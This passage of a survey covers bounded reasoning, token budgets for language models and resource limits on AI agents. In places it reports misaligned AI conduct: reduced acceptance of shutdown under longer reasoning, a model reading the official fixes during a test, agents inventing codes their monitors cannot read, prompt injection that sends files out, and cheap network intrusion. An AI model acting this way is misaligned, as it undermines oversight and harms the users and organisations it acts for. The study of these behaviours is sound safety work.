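But the guarantees barely constrain the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can change the prices on any finite number of days and still have a logical inductor. The reasoner could price "1 + 1 = 3" at 99 cents for the first million days without breaking the rule. There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait for prices to become accurate. Suppose one could calculate, for any theorem and any threshold below $1, a day after which the theorem's price would stay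 above the threshold. One could then test whether any statement was a theorem by searching for a proof while checking, for each threshold, whether the price was still too low after the calculated day. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of a statement with no proof settles below $1. But logicians have proved that no procedure can test every statement in this way.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" and say that it uses its resources inefficiently and does not decide what to think about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and does not estimate how much computation a given task needs.

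### Learning whom to believe

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, adapt the idea to decisions. Their agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, each a program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward.

A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations from time to time. The agent may continue to reject the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of what the hypothesis predicted.

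An auction among the hypotheses achieves this. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Suppose one hypothesis starts with 2 units and always predicts 0.9 but earns 0.5, while another predicts 0.6 and earns it. The first wins four rounds, which reduces its wealth to 0.5, and then the second outbids it. All the hypotheses also receive small allowances that shrink over time but never run out, so even one that has failed many times eventually gets another chance.

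Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if one option always guarantees some reward, and a fast program can identify it, the agent's average reward will be at least that high in the limit. The same is true of an option whose rewards look random to anything with the agent's computing power. If the agent repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π, it learns to take the 0.6.

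The theory also covers choices that defeat a reasoner who knows everything. In one example, the first option gives a certain reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program would take the first option and 0 if it would not. An agent that knew what it was about to choose would always have a reason to choose differently. A boundedly rational inductive agent relies only on experience. It gets nothing every time it takes the second option, so it learns to take the first. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma while each considers only its present reward, though they can also settle on many other outcomes.

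These guarantees also require extra computing time. If the hypotheses include everything that programs can compute within a given growth rate of running time, an agent that meets the conditions must, except in trivial cases, exceed that rate, though the excess can grow as slowly as the designer likes. As with prediction, a reasoner cannot fully meet a standard set by all the programs in its own class.

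The guarantees all concern the limit of an endless series of decisions, so the agent may make a million bad choices first. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a theory of the best way to use, for example, ten hours of a particular computer's time on any given problem "cannot exist". Bounded optimality is consistent with this claim because it concerns one machine and a known mix of problems. The designer of a boundedly rational inductive agent does not have to describe the mix or find the best program for it, but has no guarantee about any single decision.

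## Token budgets in language models, 2024–2026

Anyone who asks a language model a question has to decide how much computation to allow for the answer. The budget is usually a number of tokens, the units of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (Valluri, Nguyen and Grover, 2026) describes how the model generates this working one token at a time, each depending on everything before it, until it generates a marker that ends the reasoning. It then generates the answer in the same way, from both the question and the working. The working can run to thousands of tokens, and the user has to wait for all of them.

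Software can also insert the end marker early, so that the model answers from whatever working it has. These answers tend to improve as the reasoning gets longer, which makes a reasoning model roughly an interruptible algorithm. Valluri and colleagues use early answers to shorten the total wait by up to 24 per cent. Their software drafts an answer from partial working while the reasoning continues, then keeps the parts that the finished reasoning supports.

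Test-time compute is all the computation a model uses to answer a particular question. A model can use it on one long chain of reasoning. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) also lists generating several answers in parallel, searching a tree of partial solutions and correcting an answer over several rounds. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues found that extra test-time compute could improve a model's answers more than making the model bigger, and that it helped more when harder questions got more of it. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published s1, a model whose reasoning they controlled by "budget forcing", which meant inserting the end marker to stop the reasoning or the word "Wait" to prolong it. Longer reasoning generally gave better answers.

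How a model uses its tokens also matters. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 24,000 tokens for each of 30 competition problems from 2024. A single long run per problem solved 20 of them. Three runs of 8,000 tokens with a majority vote solved 19, and three runs of 6,000 plus a fourth to merge their answers solved 24. In six comparisons, covering three models and two years of problems, merging beat the single long run three times and tied three times. The budgets were minimums, enforced by adding "Wait" to keep the model reasoning, so the methods may not have used exactly equal amounts.

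### Ways to set the limit

| Method | How it works | Can the output exceed the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truncation | Software cuts off the output at a set length | No, but the answer may be missing |
| Forced stopping | Software ends the reasoning and the model answers | The reasoning can't; the answer needs its own cap |
| Training to a stated length | Developers reward the model for keeping to a length given in the prompt | Yes |
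| Effort setting | The user picks a level, such as low or high | There is no stated limit |
| Visible countdown | Software tells the model how many tokens remain | Yes |

A truncated answer is like a contract algorithm stopped early. The other methods try to leave the user with something useful.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers produce effort levels in quite different ways. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to follow keywords in its instructions. The developers of Kimi K3 penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget for each problem, while those of Inkling penalised every token during training. These two penalties apply the hard limit and the resource cost, respectively, to training. "High" on one model is therefore a poor guide to "high" on another.

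Rewarding brevity can also backfire. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a reward that fell as its reasoning got longer. The reasoning shortened at first and then grew again, mostly because wrong answers became longer.

Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.5's effort setting as affecting every token, including those that call software tools. At lower effort, the model tends to combine operations into fewer calls and to start work without explaining its plan.

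### An advisory budget and an enforced cap

Anthropic's *Task budgets* documents a token countdown for agents, which do a job by repeatedly calling tools. The software shows Claude how many tokens remain so that it can finish in an orderly way, for instance by summarising its findings.

In Anthropic's example, a developer asks for a security audit of some code and sets a budget of 100,000 tokens. Claude generates 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a command to run, which leaves 95,000. The developer's program runs the command and sends back the whole conversation with 2,800 tokens of results. Only new material counts against the budget, so after Claude generates another 4,000 tokens, 88,200 remain. The next results take 1,200 tokens and the final report takes 6,000, leaving 81,000.

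The job has used 19,000 tokens of its budget. The developer's program sent about 20,800 tokens, many of them repeated, and Claude generated 15,000. Providers charge for both input and output, though often less for repeated input, so the countdown does not reliably indicate the cost.

The budget is only advisory. Anthropic warns that Claude may exceed it when stopping in the middle of an action would do more harm than finishing. A separate setting, max_tokens, enforces a limit by cutting off the output, but it applies to each request, and a job can take any number of requests. A developer who needs a guaranteed limit on the whole job must therefore also cap the number of requests. For example, ten requests of at most 10,000 tokens each cannot generate more than 100,000 tokens in total.

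Anthropic recommends setting both a task budget, as a target, and max_tokens, as a ceiling. It advises developers to measure how many tokens their jobs use without a budget, then start with a budget near the 99th percentile of that usage. The system rejects task budgets below 20,000 tokens.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a stricter budget, which, according to Sun and colleagues, is enforced by interrupting the reasoning. This sets a firm limit on thinking but covers less than Anthropic's budget, which also counts tool results and the answer.

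### Agents that leave their budget unspent

A larger budget helps only if the agent uses it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, asked an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro to look up hard-to-find facts and limited how many times it could search the web and open pages.

| Limit for each tool | Countdown shown | Accuracy | Average searches | Cost per question |
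| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 calls hardly changed the number of searches. The agent usually stopped because it had settled on an answer or was making no progress, and fewer than one question in 100 needed more than 50 calls.

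Liu and colleagues then added a short note after each tool result with the number of calls used and remaining. With a limit of 100 calls, accuracy rose from 12.6 to 14.6 per cent. This gain is not much larger than the variation between runs, but the note helped in all nine combinations of three models and three tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Sharing tokens among questions

Suppose a company has B tokens for a batch of questions, and u_i(b_i) is the chance of a correct answer to question i with b_i tokens. It wants to

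$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_i u_i(b_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i b_i\le B$$

Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, solve this kind of problem by putting a price λ on each token and maximising

$$\sum_i u_i(b_i)-\lambda\Bigl(\sum_i b_i-B\Bigr)$$

At the best allocation, a small change in the tokens for any funded question makes no difference to this total. Setting the derivative to zero gives

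$$u_i'(b_i)=\lambda\quad\text{for every question with } b_i>0$$

In the best allocation, the last token therefore adds the same value to each question that receives any. If one more token would help question A more than the last token helps question B, the company should move a token from B to A. Unlike Milwaukee's playground managers, who couldn't measure what an extra dollar achieved, a company can test a model's accuracy at different lengths.

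The rule isn't enough by itself, because accuracy often follows an S-shaped curve. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Wan and colleagues found that very short attempts at a problem nearly always failed. Accuracy then rose steeply once the reasoning passed a certain length, and later levelled off or fell. A simple curve with an S shape is

$$u(b)=\frac{b^2}{b^2+400^2}$$

If the company has 800 tokens for four questions that all follow this curve, it can divide them in several ways:

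| Allocation | Chance for each funded question | Expected correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 tokens for each of four | 20% | 0.80 |
| 267 tokens for each of three | 31% | 0.92 |
| 400 tokens for each of two | 50% | 1.00 |
| 800 tokens for one | 80% | 0.80 |

The company should skip two questions and spend 400 tokens on each of the other two. An even split also gives every question the same marginal value, but moving tokens from one question to another then raises the total. The average value per token, u(b)/b, is a better guide. It is highest at 400 tokens, where each token adds an average of 0.00125 correct answers, so 800 tokens can produce at most one correct answer on average, which the two-question allocation achieves.

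Skipping questions doesn't help when there are enough tokens for all of them, as with 1,600 tokens, which allow 400 for each of the four questions. Skipping also lowers the score when accuracy rises quickly from the first token. If accuracy on a question given b tokens were b/(b + 400), splitting 800 tokens evenly across all four questions would give an expected 1.33 correct answers, while splitting them between two would give only 1.

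Wan and colleagues trained a small separate model to predict how much reasoning each question needs. Their program sets a minimum value per token, uses it to work out how many tokens each question should get, and skips questions whose value is too low for the tokens they would use. If the total is over budget, it raises the minimum and tries again. They tested it on 500 mathematics problems of mixed difficulty, again with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

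| Average tokens per question | Accuracy with an even split | Accuracy with token pricing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 3.0% | 14.6% |
| 512 | 12.4% | 16.4% |
| 1,024 | 17.4% | 18.8% |
| 2,048 | 21.6% | 22.8% |

At 256 tokens, a cruder rule that gave tokens only to the questions with the shortest predicted solutions scored 14.2 per cent. Nearly all the gain therefore came from skipping questions rather than from equalising marginal values. Skipping is easy to accept when one user submits the whole batch, but if each question comes from a different customer, the people with hard questions get no answer.

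The same method works when the budget limits the number of whole answers instead of tokens. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 generate between one and 16 answers to each competition problem and took a majority vote. With an average of about three answers per problem, allocating them at random gave 53.4 per cent accuracy. Using a program to predict which problems would benefit from extra answers gave 57.5 per cent with slightly fewer answers, and the best allocation in hindsight gave 58.6 per cent.

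He and colleagues found that, for Qwen3 models of three sizes, the length of the reasoning mattered mainly on problems that the model solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. The models solved easier problems and failed on harder ones at almost any length. This undermines the common advice to use the most tokens on the hardest questions.

### Three problems and one hard limit

Wan and colleagues' program divides the tokens before the model starts, whereas *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to divide them itself. The model receives three mathematics problems in a single prompt and must answer them in order. It has one limit of 512 or 1,024 tokens for the whole test, which ends when the tokens run out.

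Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, was trained to begin each problem by predicting whether it would need fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512, or whether to skip it. In a later stage of training, the model earned a point only if both its answer and its length prediction were correct. The table gives average scores out of three on test papers that put harder problems early.

| Model | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
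| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 1.27 |

With a budget of 512 tokens, the trained model beat a model with more than 400 times as many parameters. The untrained model spent most of its tokens on the early problems. Its score rose from 0.15 to 0.55 when the easiest problems came first. With 1,024 tokens, GPT-4o-mini was ahead.

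The trained model did no better with a looser limit. It still averaged only about 1.1 points with 4,096 tokens, so it had learned to skip questions and give short answers even when it had room for longer ones. The test also doesn't let the model return to a skipped question, whereas a person sitting an exam can do so if there is time left.

### When the limit is in seconds

A token limit doesn't guarantee that an answer arrives on time. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 decide whether to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples. If the answer was late, the system rejected the sample. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1 and rejecting earned nothing.

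In a separate test with no deadline, low-effort reasoning reduced the average loss due to imperfect decisions from 0.268 to 0.057 points. Medium and high effort brought no detectable further gain. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, reasoned answers that arrived in time were worth about 0.05 points more than rejecting, while late ones would have been worth about 0.25 more. Answers that took more than 400 tokens of reasoning would have been worth the most, at 0.53, but none arrived in time.

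The usual way of evaluating a model is misleading when late answers count for nothing but would have gained more than those that arrive on time. Suppose half the answers are on time and gain 0.05 on average, while the late half would have gained 0.35. Multiplying the on-time share by the average gain across all answers gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, but the system receives only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. In the experiment, this calculation overstated the value of reasoning about twofold.

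A busy server makes deadlines harder to meet. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests to one processor from 8 to 56, its total output tripled, but each answer came more slowly. This cut the effective token budget for a 45-second deadline from about 1,500 to 600, and the share of reasoned answers from Qwen3-8B that met the deadline fell from 79 to 1 per cent.

### Paying for more effort

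Sun and colleagues ran eight recent models at different effort levels. The models usually solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but not always. On a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five at "extra high" effort that it had failed at "high", but failed eight that it had solved. Repeated runs of another test suggested that such losses were about as common as chance would produce, so they don't show that more effort made any particular task harder.

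On programming tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every reasoning effort level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at the lowest effort to $1.24 at the highest. With reasoning turned off, however, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much as at low effort, because it made about four times as many calls and reread the growing conversation at each one.

Part of the apparent benefit of higher effort came from the model looking up the answers. The official fixes were still in the project's history in the programming test, and GPT-5.6 Sol read them on 16 per cent of tasks at low effort and 75 per cent at extra high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra high effort fell from 77 to 59 per cent.

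One proposed method starts with the lowest effort and retries at the highest only if a reliable check shows that the answer is wrong. On the command-line tasks, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83 to 89 per cent and reduced its cost by 17 per cent compared with a single run at the highest effort. This comparison somewhat favours the method, because it allows a second attempt at failed tasks. The method also needs a reliable check, which many users don't have.

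### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes extra reasoning that is only wasteful from extra reasoning that does harm. The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which added irrelevant statistics to simple questions, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as it was asked to reason more. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable.

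In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. When it reasoned for longer, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. A few worked examples largely corrected this. Longer reasoning also changed some answers about safety. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's responses that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 per cent, while o3's rose from 72 to 76.

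Some of the largest falls in accuracy appeared when Gema and colleagues let models choose their own length and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. In one such comparison, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 per cent. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiments that asked for different lengths, because a model may write more when it is already going wrong. On ordinary arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy.

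Later studies use other tasks, so they can't show whether newer models still stumble over the apple and the orange. Their results are mixed:

| Study | Model and task | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *CaveBench* (2026) | OpenAI's Sol, physical reasoning from images | 59.5% | 74.0% |
| *CaveBench* | Google's Gemini, same questions | 15.5% | 8.0% |
| *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) | A 32-billion-parameter R1 model, science questions | 55.6% (10,000 tokens) | 53.1% (16,000 tokens) |
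| *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) | Recognising questions with no determinate answer | 77.1% | 62.1% |

Gemini fell from 31 to 16 correct answers out of 200, which is unlikely to be chance. The R1 model's loss is small compared with the 14 points it had gained between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens. The last result is a concern for anyone who uses a model to judge whether evidence settles a question, but the same instructions hardly affected accuracy on questions that had answers.

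*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured six open models' accuracy at successive points in their reasoning. Their final accuracy was 6 to 13 percentage points below its peak. Some of that gap would appear even if longer reasoning were harmless, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually inflated by chance.

By contrast, *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on long chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what. Low reasoning effort raised accuracy by 21 points over no reasoning, and medium and high effort kept accuracy nearly perfect on chains where low effort had begun to fail. Longer reasoning still does harm in at least one 2026 model, but the harm depends on the model and the task. There is much stronger evidence that the extra tokens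 are often wasted.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

Very large budgets can also produce results that no small budget has. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof by an internal AI system that the equations of fluid motion can break down in a finite time, a question mathematicians had been trying to settle for roughly 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the effort at 10,000 agents and 88 hours. If all the agents ran throughout, they worked for 880,000 agent-hours, which would take a single agent about 100 years.

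This doesn't contradict the finding that agents often waste larger allowances. OpenAI published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. With a reliable check, one success among thousands of failures is enough. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a proof, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one. A majority vote among them would be useless, because failed attempts would far outnumber correct ones. The calculation is only an illustration, since agents that share their work do not make independent attempts.

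It is also unclear how much of the result is due to the token budget. A good idea at the start could have saved an enormous amount of searching, as Parker's did with Latin squares. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) and Conover's *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (2026) report that the result caused controversy, and OpenAI's announcement has a section on concurrent work.

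A single successful run can't show whether 1,000 agents would have been enough, or how often equally large searches fail. If the agents had found no proof in the 88 hours this run took, OpenAI would have had to decide whether to keep paying for them, with no performance profile for a problem that nobody had solved.

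## Limits imposed on AI agents for reliability and safety, from 2019

Most token limits exist to save money or time. Some researchers would limit AI systems even when more computing is available, because they expect a limited system to be easier to predict and less able to do harm. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues for such limits in detail, in response to fears about a single AI agent that keeps improving itself and pursues its own goals in the world.

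Drexler argued that nobody needs a general agent. People want services, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part, and services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation system's job ends once it has translated the text. An agent told to make as much money as possible, for ever, has a reason to gather resources and to stop people switching it off, but for a translation system, doing either would only delay the translation. Drexler thought that a large enough set of services, including one that develops new services, could do everything people hoped to get from a general agent.

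One objection is that some owners have open-ended goals. Someone who wants to get as rich as possible may prefer an agent that looks for opportunities unsupervised. Drexler accepted that people could misuse the technology this way, and wrote that following the services model "by no means guarantees" good behaviour.

Drexler also disputed the common assumption that optimising a system more strongly makes it more dangerous. Suppose developers choose the translation system with the highest value of

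$$\text{quality}-\lambda\times\text{computing}-\mu\times\text{side effects}$$

One candidate system has a quality of 90 and uses 10 units of computing. Another has a quality of 91, uses 20 units and can also plan routes for vans. If neither has side effects, any charge λ above 0.1 per unit favours the first, so stronger optimisation removes the ability to plan routes. Developers who want a narrower system can set λ well above the real price of computing.

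A penalty for computing is easy to apply because developers can measure how much a system uses. A penalty for side effects requires a way to recognise the ones people would mind. Drexler suggested training a separate model to predict human approval, but the penalty would then depend on the accuracy of that model's predictions. The objective itself can also be the problem, as in Drexler's example of XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included making conversations last as long as possible. The system learns to absorb people's attention even though each conversation ends.

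Drexler expected AI services to lack abilities unrelated to their tasks, and wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. One language model can now do both, because developers have strong incentives to build one product with many uses. Someone therefore has to add the limits that training for a single task would have supplied.

### Several limited agents instead of one

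*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a 2026 position paper by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, proposes building large systems from deliberately limited agents. It calls an agent bounded if its information, design, resources or permitted actions prevent it from achieving every goal in some set perfectly, or from doing so without cost. This definition covers more than agents that stop within a budget, since an agent that runs for ever but cannot send messages can also be bounded.

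Their hard constraints work like hard limits and their soft constraints like resource costs, except that both kinds can restrict what an agent does as well as what it uses.

| Constraint | Hard or soft | What it restricts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed budget for reasoning | Hard | Computing |
| Limit on how much text the agent can consider at once | Hard | Memory |
| Permission system | Hard | Actions |
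| Ban on outside communication | Hard | Actions |
| Charge for computing | Soft | Computing |
| Penalty for side effects | Soft | Effects |

A designer also has to know which resource an ability depends on. In an example from Hyland and colleagues, one chess program looks up moves that worked before and another searches ahead. Cutting the time per move weakens the searching program but barely affects the other, which depends on memory.

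Proponents of dividing work among narrow AI agents argue mainly that such agents are easier to test and their failures are easier to trace. If one agent plans, another writes code and a third checks it, people can monitor the messages between them. Each agent also needs only the data for its own task. For example, an office assistant that can read private files, open unknown web pages and send messages is a serious security risk, because a malicious page could instruct it to send the files to a stranger. Giving these powers to separate agents makes such an attack harder.

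Hyland and colleagues accept that such a system will have less general capability for the same amount of computing, and consider this "well worth the cost". They argue largely by analogy with organisms, firms and markets, which makes it hard to judge how large the loss would be. They say the most important open problem is working out when several agents do better than one under the same budget.

Hyland and colleagues answer several objections, including that interacting agents may be harder to predict than a single model. They concede this, but reply that people can read the messages between agents more easily than they can interpret a large model's internal calculations. This reply depends on the agents writing in plain language. Hyland and colleagues also ask how to stop agents with tight communication budgets from inventing compact codes that people cannot read. A limit on messages could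 therefore defeat the purpose of monitoring them.

Another objection is that some tasks, such as open-ended research, need broad abilities. Hyland and colleagues would allow general agents for those tasks but would not give every component broad abilities by default. They also agree that an agent coordinating all the others could become as powerful as the single system they want to avoid. They would therefore restrict the coordinator to assigning tasks under published rules and have other agents check its decisions. A coordinator with so little discretion may struggle with tasks that are hard to divide.

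### A contract for each agent

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe a team that ran four research agents in late 2025 with no budget and no stopping rule. Two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. At about $3 a minute, a $100 limit would have ended the exchange in just over half an hour.

Ye and Tan propose giving each agent a contract that states its task, the tools it may use, its budget, its time limit and what counts as success. A separate program tracks the agent's use of resources and stops the agent when it reaches a limit. The eight agent toolkits they compared could already cap the number of repetitions, much as Holzmann's rules do for loops in safety-critical code. The contract adds a single record of all the limits and the standard for success.

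An experiment tested contracts on 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and another ran it against tests and either approved it or asked for changes. The agents attempted each problem twice, once with at most 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and at most six rounds.

| Average per problem | No contract | Contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
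| Rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Calls to the model | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

Contracts reduced token use by 90 per cent and made it far more predictable, cutting the standard deviation from about 73,000 tokens to about 3,200. The agents solved 37 of 70 problems with contracts and 42 without. Ye and Tan report that this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but with so few problems, the true loss could be anywhere from zero to about 15 percentage points.

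If the averages are accurate, the contracts saved about 436,000 tokens for each solution lost. That is a good trade-off for routine code that someone can fix by hand, but a poor one if a missing solution delays a product.

The experiment cannot show how much of the saving came from the limits themselves. Agents with contracts also received updates on how much they had used and prompts that mentioned the budget. The token cap apparently never took effect, because the reported variance is too small for any of the 70 runs with contracts to have used even 30,000 tokens. Halving the number of calls accounts for a factor of two in the saving. The remaining factor of five came from using fewer tokens per call, perhaps because the prompts encouraged brevity or because shorter exchanges left less text to reread. A fairer test of the caps would give both groups the same prompts.

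Contracts may also prevent some failures. In another experiment, which involved writing 24 urgent messages during a crisis, one agent without a contract kept evaluating its work and never submitted anything, while the agent with a contract completed the same task. This is only one case, but a limit on repetitions should prevent this kind of failure.

### Dividing a budget among agents

An agent that can create other agents could evade its token limit. If an agent with 10,000 tokens creates ten helpers with 10,000 each, and every helper does the same, there will be 111 agents with 1.11 million tokens between them.

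Ye and Tan prevent this by requiring the budgets an agent hands out to add up to no more than its own. If B is the parent's budget, R is a reserve and w_j is the estimated difficulty of task j, one way to divide the tokens is

$$b_j=\frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}\,(B-R)$$

If an agent has 100,000 tokens, keeps 10,000 in reserve and divides the rest among three helpers in proportion to task difficulties of 4, 3 and 2, the helpers get 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000 tokens. If the first helper creates helpers of its own, their budgets must come out of its 40,000. The same rule applies at every level, so the total never exceeds 100,000 however many agents there are. Helpers that finish early return their unused tokens to a shared pool.

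In a test with 50 research topics, no division of the budget broke this rule. This is reassuring about the software but provides little evidence about how agents behave, because the software enforces the rule when it allocates the budgets.

The agents' token use is harder to control. The monitoring program receives a call's token count only when the call ends, so it can prevent the next call but cannot interrupt the current one. In one of the 50 trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the program stopped it.

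A developer can allow for this if each call has its own maximum. For example, if no call can use more than 8,000 tokens of input and output combined, the program can keep the total within 40,000 by not starting another call once the agent has used more than 32,000. The agent may then have to leave up to 8,000 tokens unused. The 40,000-token cap is a hard limit, unlike the advisory countdown that Anthropic shows its models.

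A hard stop can also cause damage. An agent that reaches its limit while moving customer records between two databases may leave some in neither. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that a limit enforced after the fact may come too late, because the agent may already have done something irreversible. Foster wants systems to predict an agent's resource use and intervene earlier, and agents to simplify their work as the budget runs low. In the database example, this could mean checking before the transfer starts that the agent has enough tokens left to finish or undo it.

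### Cheap actions with large effects

If the dispatcher's firm gives an AI agent 2,000 tokens and permission to email every customer, the agent could cancel the whole day's deliveries with one short message. A second agent with a million tokens, which can only save drafts for the dispatcher to approve, may waste a lot of money, but it can't email anyone as long as the permission system works. The second agent is much safer despite having 500 times as many tokens.

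Foster similarly distinguishes capability from authority. An agent may be able to delete a database without being authorised to do so for its current task. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, likewise list budgets for tokens, time, money and energy separately from safety constraints, and recommend giving agents only the permissions they need.

A modest budget may now be enough for tasks that once took a skilled team a long time. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest taking 5 hours 18 minutes at an estimated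 cost of $50.

The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The results therefore do not show that a member of the public could do the same to a real company. They do show that a serious attack can be carried out on a budget an individual could afford.

A lower spending limit of $20 a run would probably have stopped all 12 attempts, and it is still far more than the $1.24 average cost of GPT-5.6 Sol's programming tasks at the highest effort. The best argument for resource limits as a safety measure is that they can rule out long, complicated projects while allowing ordinary work.

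But the right limit is hard to choose and easy to evade. A limit of $168 would have let about half the runs succeed. Five independent attempts under that limit would cost at most $840 and have about a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. A user who can save progress and continue in a new session could get round even the $20 limit. The right limit also changes with each model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same network, so a budget that was safe for it would not have been safe for its successors. A company testing its own defences may also need as much computing as an attacker.

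Developers therefore also limit what a model will help with. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such refusals address harmful effects directly, but they are not a hard limit. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, there would be about an even chance that at least one of eight attempts would succeed. OpenAI also monitors users it considers high-risk and restricts them more tightly, which should make repeated attempts harder.

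### When limited agents combine

Limiting each agent may not limit the system as a whole. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a simple proof. Start with a set of abilities and a list of rules such as "anyone who can do both u and v can also do f". Add every new ability that the rules allow, and repeat until there is nothing left to add. Write cl(A) for the result of starting with the set A. If f is forbidden and the only rule is that u and v together give f, then

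$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u\})=\{u\},\qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{v\})=\{v\},\qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u,v\})=\{u,v,f\}$$

For example, u could be reading customers' bank details and v could be posting on a public website. An inspector who examined each agent separately would find that neither could publish the bank details, but together they could.

Spera, who has a provisional patent on a method of checking for such combinations, acknowledges that the example is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have studied the problem for decades. Of 900 records of AI systems using several tools, 42.6 per cent included a step that needed more than one ability at once. Abilities therefore often combine, but the figure does not measure how often the result is dangerous.

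To test whether agents could together gain a forbidden ability, an inspector can pool all their abilities and apply the rules for combining them until no new ability appears. If the forbidden ability never appears, no smaller group of these agents can reach it either, because adding abilities never removes any. The calculation is fast even for large systems. But someone must write down every relevant rule, and nobody can list all the ways in which several language models might combine their abilities.

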